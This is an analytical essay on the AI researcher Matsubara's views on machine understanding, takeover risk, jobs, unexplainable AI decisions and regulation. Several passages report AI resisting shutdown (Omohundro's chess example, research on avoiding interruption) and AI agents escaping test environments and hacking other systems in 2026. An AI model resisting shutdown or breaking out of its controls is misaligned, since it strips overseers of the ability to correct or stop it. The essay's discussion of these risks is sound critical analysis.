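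Even so, software is less open-ended than most of the problems Matsubara had in mind. Automated tests can score much of the work, and people still provide much of the direction. Google DeepMind said a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of its code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). In 2018 Matsubara expected people to keep the real-world problems for the time being and pass the well-defined parts to AI. Programmers now give AI much larger and vaguer parts than that division suggests, though they still decide what to build.

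### Does knowing the algorithm settle the question of meaning?

Matsubara said he could be sure that generative AI does not understand meaning because researchers know the next-word algorithm it runs on. But in the same lecture he said that deep networks are too complicated for people to work out why they give a particular answer, such as a good move in Go, although research on explaining such answers had made some progress. Researchers can know how a network is trained and how it produces a word without knowing what it has learned, and any understanding would have to be in what it has learned.

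One serious argument for his conclusion does not depend on the algorithm. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller define meaning as a relation between words and something outside language, such as what a speaker wants to achieve. They argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn this relation because text contains only one side of it. They imagine an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded people and learns to imitate their messages. It can make small talk, but it cannot help when one of them describes an attacking bear and asks what to build from some sticks, because it has never encountered a bear or a stick. The argument applies less directly to current models, which also train on images and sound.

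*Emergent World Representations* (2023), by Kenneth Li and colleagues, gives evidence on the other side. They trained a language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They could read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity. When they changed that activity to represent a different position, the model predicted moves that were legal in that position. Someone who knew only that the model predicts the next move would not have guessed that it represented the board.

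This is good evidence against Matsubara's reasoning but weaker evidence against his conclusion. Othello is the kind of small, rule-bound world in which he expects AI to do well, and a record of where the pieces are is much less than what a person means by understanding a sentence about grief. But the Othello result shows that researchers have to look inside a model to find out what it represents, and that work is advancing. Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if one counts positive and negative activations separately.

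The question may matter less than it seems for a forecast of what machines will do. In his article of about 2011, Matsubara argued that a computer need not work like a person to match one, just as birds and aeroplanes both fly but on different principles. Nor did a lack of fear make shogi programs weaker. Kubo quotes the shogi professional Koru Abe, who observed after his Denosen game that programs examine dangerous lines a person would avoid because they are not afraid.

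In his 2018 lecture on education, Matsubara described a haiku match that shows the same gap between performance and understanding in a field without clear rules for quality. In July 2018 a program competed against five people at Hokkaido University, and haiku experts marked each poem out of ten. The human team won, but the program wrote the highest-scoring poem. Matsubara was sure that the program did not understand its poems.

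## Does he fear a takeover, and which dangers does he describe?

Matsubara does not seem to fear a takeover, in which AI escapes human control and rules or removes people, although he has listed it as a possibility. Hatano had included this loss of human control in the "2045 problem". Matsubara was certain only that machines are on course to become more capable than people, which need not lead to a takeover. The dangers he describes are mostly changing jobs, unequal gains and decisions that nobody can explain.

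### Two futures

Near the end of his February 2017 slides for an audience of builders, Matsubara described an optimistic future and a pessimistic one. In the optimistic future, computers secure production and provide a basic income, people live by doing what they like, and AI watches over them. In the pessimistic one, AI comes to regard human existence as an evil, bad people use AI to dominate others, or AI manages people.

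He did not rank these outcomes or say how likely they were, although they require different precautions. An AI that always obeyed its owner could not turn against people, but it would be very useful to a dictator. It is also not obvious how AI that "watches over" people differs from AI that "manages" them. A system that reminds an old man to take his pills could use the same sensors as one that decides when he may leave the house. The important difference is whether the man can overrule the system, which the slides do not cover.

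On the next slide he described how people and AI could live together, with people doing what they are good at and want to do, and AI doing what it is good at and what people would rather avoid. He concluded that it is up to people whether AI turns out good or bad. The only institution he cited in support was JSAI's ethics committee, which had been meeting since 2014 and had recently published a draft code.

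The committee explained its thinking in *人工知能と倫理* ("Artificial Intelligence and Ethics"), by Yutaka Matsuo, Toyoaki Nishida and colleagues (2016). Matsubara was not an author, but he was still JSAI's president when the committee released the draft code on 6 June 2016. Under the code's ten articles, researchers should, among other things, contribute to humanity, obey the law, respect privacy, and test for risks and warn of them. This focus on researchers' conduct fits Matsubara's view that the outcome depends on people.

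Almost all the experts on the committee doubted that AI itself posed a risk, because nobody knew how to build a system that could rewrite itself into a better one. They thought misuse by people was a more realistic and urgent danger. One of their examples was from Dallas, where police had killed a gunman that July by detonating a bomb on a remote-controlled robot. Matsubara's lack of alarm about a takeover was therefore common among his Japanese colleagues at the time.

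Matsuo and colleagues also quoted foreign researchers who were tired of the subject, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. He and Yann LeCun had complained that people confuse intelligence with traits that humans evolved, such as the desire to survive. Bengio later changed his mind and in 2023 signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

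The committee did take some technical dangers seriously. It discussed the risk that designers give a system the wrong objective, and Google DeepMind research on training a system so that it does not learn to avoid interruption. Matsubara's own talks include no comparable discussion of how people would keep control.

### "I don't see AI as threatening people"

Matsubara's plainest statement comes from his 2018 lecture to corporate IT staff at the Fujitsu users' meeting, where he said that he did not regard AI as something that threatens people. He had just explained that clever machines make people feel their territory is under attack, so "threatens" refers mainly to people's work and standing. The remark is therefore weaker evidence of his views on extinction than an answer to a question about a takeover would be.

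In his 2018 talk to educators, Matsubara said that current AI has no motivation, and that a program doesn't write a novel because it wants to. He did not go on to argue that takeover is less of a worry because a machine without desires has no reason to turn against anyone. That argument would overlook cases like Omohundro's chess program, which has no desires but resists being switched off simply because someone gave it the goal of winning. It also wouldn't apply to a robot that has feelings, which Matsubara himself wants to build.

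Matsubara was more cautious about handing over authority. In the 2016 interview, he said that AI could reach better decisions on social issues than people can, but then added that it was "another question" whether to leave economic policy, on which "our destinies depend", to AI. He did not answer that question or say who should.

People may hand control to AI without ever deciding to. In April 2025 Matsubara told Finance Ministry staff that people already leave a considerable part of their decisions to their smartphones, such as where to eat on a business trip. An official who asks AI for a draft budget, then for the reasons behind it and then for a recommendation might never notice when AI took over economic policy. This would be close to the outcome in which AI manages people, even if the AI was not hostile. Sakai's fear that humans will "give up" concerns the same process.

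### Jobs and incomes

In his 2017 slides, Matsubara compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, when machines took over physical work and the Luddites smashed them. He expected "neo-Luddites" in this century as computers took over mental work, and said some mental jobs had already been affected. He cited an estimate by the Nomura Research Institute and Michael Osborne of Oxford that AI and robots could replace jobs held by 49% of Japan's workforce, a higher share than in other countries. Workers at risk included office clerks, bank tellers, auditors, taxi drivers and station staff.

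In the 2016 interview, he answered such figures with the example of station clerks, who used to snip passengers' tickets with scissors and collect them at the end of the journey. Automatic gates now do both, but stations still have clerks, whose job has changed. He concluded that there was no need to worry about losing job opportunities. He also pointed out that computers had created work for programmers and system engineers, and that higher productivity should raise incomes for all in a country with a shrinking population.

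The example does not fully support his argument, because it shows that an occupation can survive automation but not how many people remain in it. He gave no figures for station staff before and after the gates were introduced, and station staff also appear on his 2017 list of jobs that AI could easily replace. The ethics committee used the same example but cited better evidence, a McKinsey study of more than 2,000 tasks across 800 occupations, which found that tasks disappear rather than whole jobs. Matsuo and colleagues added that society would still have to rescue people who could not adapt.

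The other half of the 2017 list, which included copywriters, art directors and game creators among the people AI would struggle to replace, now looks doubtful. In April 2025, Matsubara told the Finance Ministry that generative AI was starting to handle work that depends on feeling and taste. He said it also already wrote his students' programming homework perfectly, though he had earlier used programming as his example of the new work that computers create.

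Unequal gains worried him more than unemployment. In 2016 he said that nobody can earn a salary at 60 with what they learned at 20, and that AI would make knowledge go out of date even faster. People who adjusted well could expect higher pay, but the gap between those who benefited from AI and those who didn't might widen. He wanted to spread the benefits to as many people as possible. The basic income in his optimistic future would be one way to do that, but he doesn't explain in the slides who would own the productive computers or how anyone would make the owners pay.

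### Decisions that nobody can explain

The danger he described most concretely was that AI gives answers without reasons. In 2018 he told the Fujitsu audience that he had asked a shogi professional to comment on a tournament between programs. The professional asked whether commentary was necessary, since the moves had gone beyond what people could understand. Matsubara said one could argue that winning is enough in shogi, but that nobody would accept a doctor who said "take this medicine, though I can't explain why", or a broker who told clients to buy a share and not ask why.

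In 2025 he told the Finance Ministry that securities firms were using AI trained on past data to decide when to buy and sell, so finance had evidently adopted it even though its choices are hard to explain. This difficulty is the closest he comes to discussing the problem of control. A doctor who doesn't know why a system recommends a drug has little basis for overruling it, and objecting gets harder the more often the system is right.

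To catch false answers, he advised in that lecture putting the same question to several AI systems and generally trusting the answer if they agree. This helps when their mistakes are independent. But he had just explained that a model may name a former prime minister as the current one because old newspaper articles remain in its training data. Several companies' models could easily have learned from the same articles and so give the same wrong answer.

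### The person with a smartphone

Matsubara presents AI to the public mostly through examples that make it familiar. He told the educators that Astro Boy is the symbol of AI in Japan. Someone who thinks first of Astro Boy is likely to imagine AI as a friend. The ethics committee blamed much of the public's fear of AI on Hollywood films such as *The Terminator*, in which machines defy people.

His other image is a person holding a smartphone. In 2017 he told the builders that people would grow wiser as "human plus AI", meaning a person and their tools counted together. He repeated the idea to corporate IT staff and educators in 2018, and in 2025 he proposed it to Finance Ministry officials as a new concept of the human being. People already rely on their phones to remember numbers and how to write kanji. He acknowledged the worry that they will think less and less, but said that a person is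 more capable with the device than without it and that this should be good enough.

The images of the smartphone and Astro Boy don't fit together very well. A smartphone is part of its owner's equipment, but Astro Boy has his own mind and conscience, so he cannot be half of somebody else. In *AI 脅威論の正体と人と AI との共生* ("The True Nature of the AI Threat Argument and the Coexistence of People and AI"), Satoshi Kurihara of Keio University distinguishes tool-type AI from autonomous AI in examining fears about AI. Matsubara wants to build autonomous AI but reassures audiences by talking about tools.

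Matsubara's main evidence that people and AI can get along came from shogi. He said in 2025 that professionals and fans had resented shogi programs from the late 2000s to the mid-2010s. They said that losing to a computer would damage a professional's dignity, and wondered whether the professional organisation could survive. The resentment ended once the programs were clearly stronger. Players now study with them, and he considered today's professionals stronger than those of ten years earlier.

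He illustrated this with a title game between Sota Fujii and Takuya Nagase, who had both prepared with AI. They followed known moves up to the 75th, on a line that AI had found to favour Fujii. Nagase then departed from it with a pawn drop he had studied, and soon attacked a silver general with a knight. Most players would have moved the silver to safety, but Fujii counterattacked with a lance instead and won. Matsubara thought Fujii was strong because he chose the kind of move that an AI can pick but most people are too frightened to play.

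Other experts report similar gains. Habu thinks people who bring their own questions to AI may master in six months what used to take five years. In *AIについての追記* ("A Further Note on AI"), the University of Tokyo mathematician Hokuto Konno (2026) wrote that AI had sharpened his understanding by helping him construct examples and counterexamples he had never had time to work out. He compared this to the deeper understanding of top Go and shogi players, and he now uses more pens and paper than before. But Konno warned students against handing their thinking over to AI, and told them to check their understanding by explaining every line to someone else without notes.

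Shogi also shows a limit of "human plus AI", in a case that Matsubara's 2017 slides include. In October 2016, days before a title match, the professional player Hiroyuki Miura was suspended on suspicion of consulting a smartphone during games. He denied it, and an independent committee found him innocent, though it considered the suspension unavoidable. Players may study with AI on a smartphone, but they may no longer use phones during a game.

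The ban protects a contest between people, which a hospital or a ministry does not need. But it also points to a problem outside games, because "human plus AI" is better than AI alone only while the human still adds something. A player who secretly followed a much stronger program would do nothing except move the pieces. Shogi professionals kept their careers after the programs surpassed them because the public enjoys watching people play. Few customers would pay to watch a person audit accounts, so auditors are unlikely to keep their jobs for the same reason.

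Matsubara expects the old resentment to return in one field after another. In 2025 he said it was natural for people to feel their dignity was under attack when something else could do the work they cared about. He considered the online quarrels over generative AI partly unavoidable in a period of transition. His explanation accounts for wounded pride, but an illustrator who loses commissions also has a practical complaint.

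### The comparison with cars

In the same 2025 lecture he argued to the Finance Ministry staff that banning generative AI is pointless, because once people know that a technology is possible, they will reproduce it even if nobody tells them how. He compared generative AI to cars. Other companies quickly copied the Ford Model T, which he called the world's first car. (It was an early mass-produced one; others had built cars more than twenty years before.) Japanese craftsmen had likewise learned to make guns by examining a finished one.

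When cars were new, there were no driving licences or speed limits, and society made the rules as it went along. Cars still kill people, but society has weighed the benefits against the harm and continues to use them. He expected the same of generative AI, which he acknowledged could be misused. He therefore objects to bans rather than to regulation in general. He did not tell the government officials which rules AI needs. More than a year later, the first part of Science Portal's interview series *The AI Act* (August 2026) still described Japan as having no law that comprehensively regulates the development and use of AI.

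Matsubara's claim that a ban is pointless is stronger for ordinary generative AI than for the most advanced systems. His example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built a capable model cheaply, supports the claim. But he also explained that OpenAI buys expensive processors from Nvidia to get the best performance. Copying a leading model takes a very large number of chips that few companies can make, unlike copying a gun, which a craftsman could do in his own workshop. Governments could restrict those chips and slow the development of the most powerful systems, even if they could never eliminate the weaker ones.

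Other comparisons lead to different rules. In *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future*, Prashant Rao (2026) reported that one of the "godfathers" of AI wanted it "approached like other critical technologies" such as medicine or aviation. Manufacturers must show that a new drug or airliner is safe before the public uses it, whereas many of the rules for cars came after accidents. Learning from accidents is acceptable if the harm from each one is limited, as in a car crash, but it does not protect against a first accident from which people could not recover.

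### Can people keep AI a tool?

There is a good case for treating AI as a tool, because a tool has an owner and a user whom the law can hold responsible. The American legal scholar Danielle Keats Citron (2026), in *｢AI暴走論｣はAI企業が自社を免責するための詭弁だ* ("'Runaway AI' Is a Sophistry That AI Companies Use to Excuse Themselves"), argues that talk of machines out of control helps companies escape blame, and that strict legal liability is the only way to prevent harm. Matsubara's claim that people decide whether AI is good or bad also places responsibility on people, and it keeps attention on misuse, which doesn't depend on any future breakthrough. SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, is also concerned about misuse. Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reported his October warning in *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands could be "super dangerous"*.

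But liability and good intentions only help if people can still correct the machine, and Matsubara assumes they can. Unlike a car, an AI system might look for ways around its controls. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. *犬猿の仲が急接近、AI大手がそろって「減速」訴える不自然さ* ("Sworn Rivals Draw Close: The Oddness of AI Giants All Calling for a 'Slowdown'", MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, September 2026) attributes the hacking incidents behind the industry's sudden calls for caution to defective, badly trained models rather than excessively clever ones.

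That diagnosis weakens the case for an imminent takeover by a superior mind, but it does not support the assumption that AI stays a tool. If a badly trained system can already act outside its operators' direction, people can lose control well before machines surpass them. Matsubara would need to explain how operators could detect such a failure and stop the system, especially when they cannot follow its reasoning.

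By autumn 2026, the Japanese media were covering these questions regularly. J-CAST News reported in *AIは「人類の制御を超えて暴走しかねない」* ("AI 'Could Run Wild beyond Humanity's Control'", September 2026) that the Communist legislator Taku Yamazoe was calling for a debate on international regulation. Science Portal discussed uncontrollable AI with Susumu Hirano, a professor of AI law, in the second part of its series. In *｢AIが私たちを滅ぼす｣著名研究者の警告から始まった『AI開発減速論』の現在地* ("'AI Will Destroy Us': Where the Slowdown Debate Stands"), Munenori Taniguchi (2026) told business readers how a former Anthropic researcher's warning of human extinction had started a worldwide argument.

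Matsubara's announced subjects that year were different. His June interview was about what people should cultivate in themselves, and Ritsumeikan University (2026) announced his public lecture on 14 October as "What Is Making, in the Age of AI?" Either could include a remark about safety, but his known argument against a ban dates from April 2025, before the disclosures about escaped agents, and his statement that AI does not threaten people is from 2018, four years before ChatGPT.
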